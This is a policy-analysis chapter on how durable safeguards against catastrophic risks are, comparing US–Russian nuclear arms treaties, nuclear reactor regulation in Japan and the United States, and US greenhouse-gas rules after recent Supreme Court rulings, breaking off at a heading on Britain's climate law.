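A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting to ratify a treaty. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, six more than the minimum. But presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002. Trump did the same with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned. The Constitution contains no procedure for ending a treaty. Members of Congress challenged President Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979,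 and the courts have still not settled whether a president can end a treaty alone.

The table summarises the main treaties, most of which appear in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

| Agreement and year signed | What it limited | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against missiles | US withdrawal in 2002 |
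| SALT II, 1979 | Missile launchers and bombers | Never ratified |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range (banned) | US withdrawal in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads; 1,600 launchers and bombers | Expired in 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 2,200 deployed warheads | Replaced by New START in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Expired in 2026 |

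The Russian legislature does little to protect treaties from a president's change of mind. Both houses approved New START in January 2011 and approved its suspension in 2023 within a day of Putin's announcement. In practice, the Russian president can decide alone to join or leave a treaty. A US president can also leave one alone, but needs a large Senate majority to join.

These arrangements make a treaty fragile in both countries, and a fixed term makes it more fragile. New START expired without either government having to take responsibility for withdrawing. Keeping binding limits in force would have required negotiating a successor while Russia was fighting in Ukraine, then winning 67 votes in the US Senate if every senator voted. In its 2010 resolution, the Senate also insisted that further arms reductions be made by treaty. A president can still make a non-binding promise, as Putin proposed,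 but the next president can drop it.

The Senate had required a yearly report on Russian compliance with New START, and the State Department published an unclassified version. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired* points out that these reports ended with the treaty, which makes it harder for legislators and the public to question the government's claims about Russian forces.

### Why warhead numbers fell

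In 1986 the United States had about 23,000 nuclear warheads, according to declassified government records, and the Soviet Union had perhaps 40,000, according to an outside estimate. Today the United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000, with about 1,700 deployed on strategic weapons, according to expert estimates in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The 4,000 excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The two countries did not necessarily break New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, because such estimates usually include weapons stored at bomber bases, which the treaty did not count individually.

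The combined total has fallen by almost nine-tenths, but no treaty required a cut of that size. START I and its successors limited deployed long-range weapons and did not require either side to dismantle the warheads it took off missiles. The timing also suggests that the end of the Cold War contributed more to the decline than the treaties did. More than three-fifths of the American reduction since 1986 had happened by the autumn of 1994, shortly before START I took effect, when the American stockpile was down to about 11,000 warheads.

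Many of those early cuts were in short-range weapons. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of them from its army and navy, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar steps the following week. They did this without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet threat to Western Europe was receding, and Gorbachev had good reason to bring scattered warheads under tighter control as his country broke apart. In the 1990s Russia also could not afford to maintain the whole arsenal it had inherited.

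The treaties had more effect on long-range weapons. The INF Treaty eliminated a class of missiles, and START I committed both sides to cuts that a later government might otherwise have reversed. New START probably restrained Russia somewhat, since Russia was still close to the warhead limit in 2024, and a country that did not want more warheads might have stayed well below it. But the limit may have matched the force Russia wanted, and nobody can observe what either country would have built without the treaties.

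A war fought with 1,550 warheads on each side would still be a global catastrophe, so cutting the number of warheads does not reduce the danger proportionately. Arms control may reduce the risk more by making war less likely than by shrinking arsenals, if it leaves governments less afraid of a surprise attack.

### Whether limits need good relations

Putin defended the suspension by saying that the earlier treaties had been signed in a "climate of trust" that no longer existed, RTVE reports. Many critics of arms control would agree that governments accept limits when they already get on well, and would add that governments abandon limits when they need them most. Both START I and New START came during periods of better relations. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Expiration of New START* describes the treaty as effectively dead from 2023, and argues that keeping its limits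 would now harm NATO's security.

The two countries have sometimes agreed to limits and kept to them while relations were poor. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 agreements while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War. Russia and the United States met New START's limits four years after Russia seized Crimea, and inspections continued until the pandemic. The treaty stayed in force through years of worsening relations, but its verification broke down during the full-scale war in Ukraine.

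Supporters also argue that inspections and data improve relations, or at least slow their decline, by keeping worst-case estimates down. Suppose a planner knows that a rival has 100 missiles that can each carry one to six warheads. The rival could have 100 to 600 warheads, so a cautious planner will prepare for 600. If the rival declares 300 and spot checks confirm its figures, the planner can prepare for 300, and the rival then has less to fear from the planner's response.

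The State Department's doubts about Russian compliance in 2024 give this argument some support. But officials thought any excess was small, so satellites and other intelligence had kept the uncertainty fairly low two years after the data stopped. The uncertainty is likely to grow as the last Russian declarations, from 2022, age. It is harder to show that better information led either government to buy fewer weapons.

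Both countries have warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles much faster than they could build new ones. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations on New START, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that Russia could get ahead in loading stored warheads if the United States began expanding its deployed force.

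## Nuclear reactor regulators in Japan and the United States

A nuclear reactor accident can be a national disaster, but unlike a nuclear war, it falls well short of a global catastrophe. The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant forced as many as 160,000 people from their homes, according to International House of Japan (2026). Japanese authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the disaster's aftermath, many of them among elderly evacuees.

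People who want to control other dangerous technologies often propose reactor licensing as a model. Under this model, an expert agency can refuse a company permission to do something hazardous. Unlike the parties to an arms treaty, the agency has courts and police to enforce its decisions. It must also be free to make unwelcome decisions. Japan's regulator lacked that freedom before 2011, and the American regulator has been losing it since 2025.

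### How reactor licensing works

A company that wants to run a reactor must show in a safety case that the plant will be safe. The safety case describes the plant and its site and covers events that could cause damage, such as a burst pipe, a power cut, an earthquake or a flood. For each event, the company must show that the plant could still stop the chain reaction, cool the fuel and contain the radioactive material. The most severe events that the plant must withstand make up its "design basis". Engineers may give little thought to anything worse, so where the design basis ends is one of the regulator's most important decisions.

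The regulator's engineers review the safety case, question the company and sometimes run their own models. They can also compare the estimated risk with a benchmark. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) benchmark for damage to the reactor core is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. In the United States a separate committee of experts advises on new plants, and opponents can ask for a hearing before the NRC grants a licence.

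Once the plant is running, inspectors check that it still matches the safety case. The regulator can demand repairs, fine the owner or shut the plant. Owners take the threat of a shutdown seriously because a one-gigawatt reactor that sells electricity at $45 per megawatt-hour loses about $1.1m in sales each day it is idle.

### Japan's regulator before 2011

Japan had a licensing law, trained engineers and regular inspections. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which the government set up in 2001, reviewed and inspected the reactors. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials routinely moved between the ministry's regulatory and promotional sides, so someone who ordered an expensive shutdown might later work for the people whose plans it had disrupted. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, checked NISA's work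 but had little power of its own.

NISA also depended on the companies for knowledge. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, calculated how high a tsunami might reach there. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 m above sea level.

| Date | Basis of the figure | Tsunami height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Original licence, using a 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 m |
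| 2002 | TEPCO's recalculation, using a civil engineering society's method | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | TEPCO's trial calculation, using a government earthquake assessment | Up to 15.7 m |
| 2009 | TEPCO's estimate from a tsunami in the year 869 | About 9 m |
| 11 March 2011 | Actual flooding around reactors 1 to 4 | About 15 m |

The 2008 figure was based on a July 2002 assessment by the government's earthquake research body, which warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast. It put the chance within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch. According to evidence from later lawsuits, NISA asked TEPCO that August to calculate the effects of such an earthquake off Fukushima, but TEPCO's staff objected and NISA dropped the request.

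A 6% chance of such an earthquake over 30 years is about 0.2% a year, or 1 in 500. A flood above ground level would probably have wrecked the reactors, because most of the emergency generators and electrical switchgear were in basements. A study group that included NISA and TEPCO had recognised by 2006 that such a flood could cut off all power. Even if only one in ten of these earthquakes had flooded the site, they alone would have put the yearly risk at 1 in 5,000, twice the American benchmark.

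TEPCO could point out that seismologists disagreed about the 2002 assessment and that the body that issued it had little confidence in its own probabilities. In July 2008, TEPCO's managers asked the civil engineering society to study the question instead of starting work on defences. That might have been reasonable if they had taken cheap precautions in the meantime, such as installing watertight doors or putting a generator on higher ground. They did not, and they gave NISA the 15.7 m figure only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

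Well before then, NISA had enough information to ask harder questions. In 2009 a geologist on one of its own panels pressed TEPCO about the tsunami of 869, and NISA learned that a repeat might reach about 9 m, far above the plant's official figure. It left the subject for a later stage of a safety recheck it had ordered in 2006. TEPCO postponed its deadline for the recheck from 2009 to 2016, and NISA did not stop it. The law gave NISA no clear power to hold existing reactors to new standards. Officials also worried that ordering upgrades would amount to admitting that the plants were unsafe and would help residents who were suing to close them.

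An upgrade was possible, since the owner of Tokai No. 2, a plant farther down the coast, raised a wall after the prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. The work was unfinished in March 2011, but the wall kept enough cooling pumps dry to shut the reactor down safely.

It is less certain that an order from NISA would have prevented the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled by three votes to one that the state did not owe residents damages. The majority reasoned that NISA would have required a sea wall designed for the tsunami in TEPCO's calculation, and that the real tsunami was larger and came from a different direction. The dissenting judge replied that NISA could also have required watertight buildings, which would have protected the generators wherever the water came from. His engineering argument is convincing, but a regulator that had failed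 to obtain a calculation from TEPCO in 2002 might not have insisted on both a sea wall and watertight buildings.

### What the Diet's investigation concluded

The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa to investigate the Fukushima accident. The commission interviewed 1,167 people and reported in July 2012 that the accident was "manmade". It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator, and described their relationship as regulatory capture.

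Two examples from Japan show how regulatory capture can work without bribes. In the early 1990s, the Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electrical power, the kind of failure that later destroyed the Fukushima reactors. It asked the power companies to help write the explanation of why they didn't need to. After the attacks of September 2001, American regulators ordered plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion. NISA, the Japanese regulator, learned of these measures but did not pass them on to the companies. The Diet's investigating commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident. In both cases, officials avoided a conflict with the industry over an event that seemed remote.

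Investigators disagreed about the cause of the accident. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a scholarly comparison of four investigations, found that each investigating body expected the others' results to be biased. TEPCO's own inquiry put most of the blame on a tsunami larger than anyone had foreseen. That defence is hard to accept because the company's engineers had calculated almost the right height in 2008. Kurokawa was criticised for attributing the failure to Japanese habits of obedience. Regulatory capture happens in many countries, and blaming a culture makes it easier to overlook the people who made the decisions.

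### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

The Diet abolished both regulators in 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA comes under the environment ministry for administrative purposes but makes its own decisions. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent and cannot dismiss them over a disagreement. The law also restricts the return of NRA staff to the ministries that promote nuclear power. New standards followed in 2013, and this time the law required existing reactors to meet them.

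All of Japan's reactors had to pass a new review before they could restart. Japan had 54 before the Fukushima accident. The first reactor restarted under the new standards in August 2015, and about 15 had restarted by early 2026. Some reviews took more than ten years, and local opposition and court orders delayed other reactors.

The NRA has also ruled against plant operators. In 2019 it refused to extend the deadline for building emergency control centres that could survive a terrorist attack, and one of the reactors at Sendai, in southern Japan, had to shut down in March 2020 because its centre was unfinished. In 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from loading fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, after finding serious security failures, and kept the ban in place for over two years. In November 2024 it rejected a restart for the first time, because it could not rule out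 an active fault beneath reactor 2 at Tsuruga. NISA had never taken comparable action over earthquake or tsunami risk.

Two of the old weaknesses remain. The NRA still relies on the companies for data. Tsuruga's owner rewrote geological records during the review, and in January 2026 the owner of the Hamaoka plant admitted that it might have chosen earthquake data improperly, so the NRA halted that review too. The Diet can also take back the NRA's powers. In 2023 it moved the limit on how long reactors may operate from the NRA's law to one that the economy ministry administers. One of the five commissioners voted against the NRA's part in the change.

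### The design of the American commission

The United States had dealt with the conflict between promotion and safety much earlier. The Atomic Energy Commission originally handled both, but in 1974 Congress split it up and gave safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The president appoints the NRC's five commissioners with the Senate's consent and chooses the chair from among them. They serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Under the 1974 law, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.

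President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. According to the order, only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. It gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one could keep running. It also required the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale and to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes another requirement, a faster route to approval for designs that the energy or defence departments have already tested.

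Three weeks later, in June 2025, the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said that the president had given no cause and had broken the law. The 1974 law was still in force, but it might no longer protect commissioners, because in May the Supreme Court had let the president remove members of two other agencies while their lawsuits continued.

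### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Rebecca Slaughter was a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition and also has a part in AI policy. Trump dismissed her in March 2025 because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could legally dismiss her.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned from the opening words of Article II of the Constitution, which give "the executive Power" to one president. He argued that a president needs others to help carry out the laws, and can answer for them only if he can dismiss them. Roberts relied on debates in the first Congress in 1789 and on *Myers*, a 1926 case about a dismissed postmaster. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal at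 will on the ground that the agency's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts wrote that the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue in federal court are all executive.

The ruling does not mention the NRC's commissioners by name, and Roberts wrote that it does not settle "the fate of officials not before us". But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that the decision likely reaches commissions with powers like the FTC's, and the NRC writes binding rules and decides contested licences. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) goes further and treats the NRC commissioners' protection from removal as already gone. A dismissed commissioner could still sue but would have little to argue.

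In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed the management of nuclear energy first among the functions that Congress and past presidents had chosen to insulate from party politics. She argued that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* for 90 years and had given agencies broad powers because the president would not fully control them. She also warned that the majority's reasoning might extend below the commissioners. If every official who exercises executive power must answer to the president, so might the civil servants who review safety cases. The government's lawyer had accepted at the hearing that its reasoning also applied to lower-ranking officers.

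Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared some of this concern. He wrote that the agencies' powers had "just been reassigned to the President". Congress could take them back only with a majority large enough to override a veto. He wanted the courts to limit how much power Congress can hand over in the first place, using doctrines they have already used against environmental agencies.

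The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently. Roberts suggested that it might follow a separate tradition dating from the national banks of the 1790s and 1810s, which no president fully controlled. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in office. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal without cause. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) considers the constitutional question still open. Semafor's *supreme court punts on future fed firings* notes that the justices declined to define what counts as cause.

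Sotomayor asked why the danger of political interference should justify protection for monetary policy alone. The majority answered that the early republic had a national bank but no safety regulators of this kind. That history may be a sound basis for reading a constitution, but it is unrelated to how much harm a regulator could do by giving in to political pressure. Judged by that potential harm, a reactor regulator has a strong claim to the same protection.

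### What has changed at the NRC

Most of the recent changes at the NRC carry out the 2025 order, and several were under way before the Court ruled. Because of the ruling, commissioners who resist the changes now risk dismissal. The president had already told independent agencies in 2025 to submit major rules for White House review, and National Law Review notes that he can now enforce this by removing anyone who refuses.

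The NRC has moved quickly. In September 2026 it proposed an overhaul of its licensing and oversight regulations, which Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* links to the order's aim of encouraging new nuclear power. In October it finalised a rule that lets companies reuse test data from energy and defence department projects. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that some of the data might be classified and that those departments accept different levels of risk. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC responded by adding text confirming that its safety standards still apply and promised to keep conducting its own reviews.

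A rule published on 3 November sets strict deadlines for hearings at which opponents contest a licence, usually within an overall schedule of 12 or 18 months. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC dropped two proposals that would have made licences harder to contest. One would have restricted representation by people who are not lawyers, and the other would have made opponents argue their whole case before the NRC agreed to hear it.

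Two weeks later the NRC narrowed the work of its expert safety committee. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee will no longer automatically review licence renewals or check the NRC's safety research every three years. It also loses the right to propose a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. Its reviews will not cover emergency planning outside the plant, although evacuation caused much of the human harm at Fukushima. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The NRC expects the change to save less than $400,000 a year, so the case for it depends on whether it speeds up decisions.

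The NRC has lost staff, and the White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". These losses may affect safety more than any single rule, because reviewers with less experience and time are more likely to accept a company's calculations. NISA came to depend on TEPCO in much the same way.

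The NRC is also issuing licences sooner. On 9 November it approved construction of a four-reactor plant at a chemical works in Texas, the third advanced reactor project it had cleared in 2026. August (2026), in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*, reports that NRC staff finished the safety review a month early, and that the plant needs a second licence before it can operate. The NRC attributes the speed to a dedicated team and close work with the applicant. Not every review is fast, and the NRC has extended its review of a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee to June 2027. Nobody will know for years whether the quicker reviews missed anything.

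### Whether a president should be able to dismiss regulators

Critics of independent agencies object first that their leaders are unelected. Caruso (2026) argues in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that such officials could make policy and punish companies with no meaningful check. Voters who dislike a president's nuclear policy can vote the president out, but under the old law they might have had to wait years for the commissioners to change.

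They also argue that an insulated agency can do harm by delay. People blame a regulator for an accident at a plant it approved, but hardly anyone blames it for the pollution from a coal plant that keeps running because a reactor is late. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that air pollution from European coal power caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces nearly 8 terawatt-hours a year, so each year of delay would cause almost 200 deaths if coal filled the gap, and far fewer if gas, wind or solar power did. Licensing accounts for only part of the delay. The NRC licensed two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, in February 2012, but construction problems kept the first from entering service until 2023.

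Defenders of independence answer that regulators who can be fired for refusing a president's directions will seldom refuse. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity and gas markets, provides some evidence. It resisted Trump's efforts to favour coal in his first term. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that Jody Freeman of Harvard Law School strongly doubted it would do so again. Eleven former commissioners warned the Court that letting presidents dismiss members at will could make the commission partisan. But Mondaq's *Slaughtering The Independent Agency?* shows that the commission was already following presidential directions in 2025, while its members still had legal protection from dismissal.

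Elections are also a poor check on rare disasters. Suppose looser rules raised each reactor's yearly risk of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. In a fleet of 94 reactors, roughly the size of the American one, the chance of at least one core damage accident during a four-year presidential term would rise from 0.4% to 3.7%. The president who loosened the rules would get credit for every new plant and have a better than 96% chance of leaving office before one had an accident. These risk figures are invented, but the same problem affects any rule against a rare disaster.

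Japan's experience supports neither side completely. NISA failed because its officials shared the industry's interests and relied on its data, not because a prime minister dismissed its head. Protection from dismissal would have solved neither problem, and an elected leader who wanted safer reactors might even have dismissed officials to weaken their ties to the industry. But Japan's leaders wanted more nuclear power, as American leaders do now, so political control would have pushed the regulator in the same direction as the industry.

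A president may hold back from dismissing regulators even when the law allows it. Gorsuch points out that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, never had formal protection in its statute, yet in practice had much the same independence as agencies that did. *Slaughter* allows presidents to dismiss commissioners but does not require it, so a later president could leave the NRC's members in place. Congress can still question the commissioners and control their budget. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and will chair the committees that do this from January.

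## Greenhouse-gas rules in the United States and Britain

Congress wrote a statute specifically for regulating nuclear reactors, but it has never passed a law to limit greenhouse gases in general. Presidents who wanted limits have therefore used the Clean Air Act of 1970, which dealt mainly with smog and other local pollution. Britain passed a climate law in 2008. Both countries have capable civil services and courts that governments obey, but Britain's rules have lasted better. In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed all its greenhouse-gas limits on vehicles and declared that it had no power to set any. The British law is still in force, although two opposition parties want to end it.

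Climate rules have to last a long time to do much good. Almost everyone uses fossil fuels, whereas governments could protect the ozone layer by closing a limited number of chemical plants. Much of the carbon dioxide from burning these fuels stays in the air for centuries, so each year's emissions add to those of earlier years.

### An old statute and a new pollutant

Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards for pollutants from new vehicles that, in its judgement, contribute to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 1999 campaigners asked EPA to apply this section to greenhouse gases. EPA refused in 2003, arguing that the Act did not cover global climate change and that vehicle standards would be a poor way to tackle it.

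Massachusetts and other states sued, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), a Harvard Law School analysis critical of EPA's current position, sets out the reasoning. The Court had "little trouble" finding that greenhouse gases fitted the Act's broad definition of a pollutant, which confirmed EPA's authority to regulate them. The ruling also took away much of EPA's freedom not to regulate. EPA could decline only if it found that the gases did not contribute to climate change, or if it gave a reasonable explanation for being unable or unwilling to decide. Doubts about whether regulation was good policy were not enough.

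In December 2009 EPA made the "endangerment finding", a formal decision that six greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare and that vehicles contribute to the threat. EPA estimated that vehicles produced 4.3% of annual global emissions. The finding required EPA to set limits on vehicle emissions in separate rules, and the first standards applied to cars of model year 2012.

EPA then tried to regulate buildings and factories. It reasoned that if greenhouse gases were pollutants, any large source of them needed a permit, which could have included office blocks and hotels. In 2014 the Supreme Court rejected this as an enormous expansion of EPA's authority that Congress had not clearly approved. The Court still let EPA regulate greenhouse gases from plants that needed permits for other pollutants, and it left the endangerment finding in place.

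### The Clean Power Plan and the major questions doctrine

In August 2015 the Obama administration issued the Clean Power Plan, which aimed to cut carbon dioxide from power plants to 32% below the 2005 level by 2030. It relied on section 111 of the Act, which lets EPA base limits on the "best system of emission reduction". EPA decided that the best system included moving production from coal to gas, and from both to wind and solar power. Its limit for existing coal plants was 1,305 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, stricter than the 1,400 pounds for new ones. An existing plant could not realistically meet that limit by improving its own equipment, so its owner would have to run it less or pay for cleaner electricity elsewhere.

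Many states and companies sued to block the Clean Power Plan. On 9 February 2016 the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the plan until the case was over. No lower court had yet ruled on the plan, and the justices had never before suspended a regulation at that stage. In 2019 the first Trump administration replaced the plan with a weaker rule limited to improvements at each power plant, which a federal appeals court struck down in January 2021.

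In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that EPA had exceeded its powers with the original plan. The majority applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a novel power of great economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly granted it. A plausible reading of general words is not enough. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that EPA had found this power in a rarely used section, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar schemes. EPA could still require each plant to run more cleanly, but could no longer set limits designed to shift the country's electricity from one fuel to another.

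Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that Congress uses broad language because it cannot foresee every problem, and that the Court was ignoring what the statute said. Her objection is especially strong for catastrophic risks, because a rule against a large new danger is likely to be both expensive and unprecedented, and those features trigger the doctrine. The majority's answer is that elected legislators should make such decisions. That division of labour is reasonable if the legislature can act, but the Senate never passed the climate bill that the House of Representatives approved in 2009, and Congress has not come close to passing general emissions limits since.

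### A target met without the rule

American power plants emitted about 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2005 and about 1.6 billion in 2019, a fall of around a third. This met the Clean Power Plan's 2030 target eleven years early, although the plan never took effect. Coal supplied 23% of the country's electricity in 2019, less than the 27% EPA had expected in 2030 under the plan.

Cheap gas from hydraulic fracturing was the main cause of the fall in the American power sector's carbon emissions. Burning gas releases roughly half as much carbon dioxide as burning coal for the same electricity. John Coglianese, Todd Gerarden and James Stock estimated in 2020 that the fall in gas prices relative to coal explained 92% of the drop in American coal production from 2008 to 2016, and that environmental regulations explained another 6%. The US Energy Information Administration attributed about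 three-fifths of the power sector's cumulative emissions reductions from 2005 to 2019 to gas replacing coal, and the rest to wind, solar and other carbon-free sources. Weak demand for electricity also kept emissions down. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2021 that Americans used no more electricity in 2020 than in 2005, although official forecasters had expected strong growth.

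EPA's own analysis concluded in 2019 that reviving the Clean Power Plan would by then have made almost no difference. Emissions had fallen without the plan, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they fall only when a rule compels them to. The finding also sits poorly with the claim, made in court by the plan's opponents, that it would transform the industry at ruinous cost.

Federal tax credits and state mandates helped to pay for the wind and solar farms, and limits on mercury and other toxic pollution sped up the closure of some coal plants. The result therefore does not show that the power sector needed no policy. The target was also easier to meet than it looked in 2015, much as Russia's early limits on ozone-depleting chemicals were easy to meet during a slump. Switching from coal to gas cuts emissions only once, and gas plants without carbon capture cannot bring emissions close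 to zero.

### The end of deference

For forty years, the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case about the Clean Air Act, gave EPA some protection by requiring judges to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. It also let a new president replace one reasonable reading with another. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to determine a statute's "single, best meaning" themselves. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but courts decide whether it has done so and how far that discretion goes.

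The change makes legal interpretations more durable, whichever side they favour. Under *Chevron*, an administration that wanted weaker climate rules could adopt a narrow reading of the Clean Air Act, and the next could restore the broad one. Now, once a court has declared the narrow reading the best one, a later EPA is bound by it.

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

The second Trump administration is trying to obtain such a ruling. A president can redirect EPA quickly because its administrator has always been removable at will. In 2025 EPA proposed to repeal the endangerment finding, arguing partly that climate science was unreliable and citing a report by five scientists recruited by the Energy Department. A federal court found that the department had broken the law requiring advisory committees to be open and balanced, and the National Academies of Sciences submitted a report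 that supported the 2009 finding. EPA dropped the scientific argument from the final repeal.

The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), which took effect on 20 April, rests on legal grounds. The agency argues that section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It adds that using vehicle standards to address climate change is a major question on which Congress has not clearly spoken, and that such standards would be futile. According to its modelling, all greenhouse-gas emissions from American vehicles would add only 0.037°C to global temperatures and 1.4 cm to sea levels by 2100.

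The futility argument would excuse nearly everyone. If American vehicles produce 4.3% of global emissions, 23 sources of that size would account for the total, and each could make the same argument. So could every actor in Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability. The Supreme Court rejected a version of this argument in 2007, when it said that agencies usually "whittle away" at massive problems over time. EPA's argument about democracy is better, because the legislators of 1970 almost certainly did not mean to decide how fast the country should give up petrol cars.

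Even some lawyers who agree with that point expect EPA to have trouble in court. A law professor who once drafted a brief defending EPA's present reading of the statute calls the agency's arguments weak in *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He reasons that the Supreme Court decided the question in 2007, and that Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Loper Bright* that earlier rulings on the meaning of statutes still stand. If the Court misread the Act, he argues, Congress is the body that should correct the mistake.

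But all five justices in the 2007 majority have since left the Court, while three of the four dissenters remain and three more conservatives have joined them (Nilsen, 2026, *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*). Neil Gorsuch, one of the newer justices, wrote in a 2026 tariff case that the Court's 2014 ruling had excluded greenhouse gases from the term "air pollutant". Kranz and colleagues reply that the ruling was far narrower than that. If five justices accept EPA's reading, only Congress could restore the agency's authority.

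The case has moved slowly. Health and environmental groups sued on the day EPA published the repeal, and a coalition of states and cities followed in March. Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* shows that the challengers asked in April to postpone the main arguments while EPA considered petitions to reopen the rule. They objected that the public had had no chance to comment on the futility modelling. The court had set no timetable for written arguments by mid-August, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on a blog sceptical of climate policy. Lotshaw's *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (2026) reports that on 5 October the judges refused young plaintiffs' request to suspend the repeal during the case. A final decision could take years, and until then carmakers face no federal greenhouse-gas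 limits.

EPA is dismantling the power-plant rules separately. The Biden administration's 2024 rules would have required many coal plants to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide. EPA repealed these requirements in September 2026, effective 16 November. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) explains that EPA relied mostly on cost and technical feasibility, so a court could rule on the repeal without deciding whether the agency may regulate these emissions. A further proposal would withdraw the findings behind the remaining power-plant limits. A group of mostly Democratic states has challenged the September repeal, according to Setty's *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules* (2026). Three presidents have issued federal plans to limit carbon dioxide from existing power plants, but no plant has had to cut its emissions under any of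 them.

Industry generally did not ask for the endangerment finding to be repealed. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked a federal lawsuit against power companies over their emissions because Congress had given EPA the job of regulating them. If EPA no longer has that job, the companies' protection from such lawsuits may weaken. Several states and cities are already suing oil companies for damages under state law, and the Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to hear a case on whether such suits can go ahead. American climate policy could therefore shift from preventive regulation to liability. However, millions of sources share responsibility for the harm, and this is one of the situations in which Shavell expected liability to work badly.

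### How Britain's Climate Change Act works

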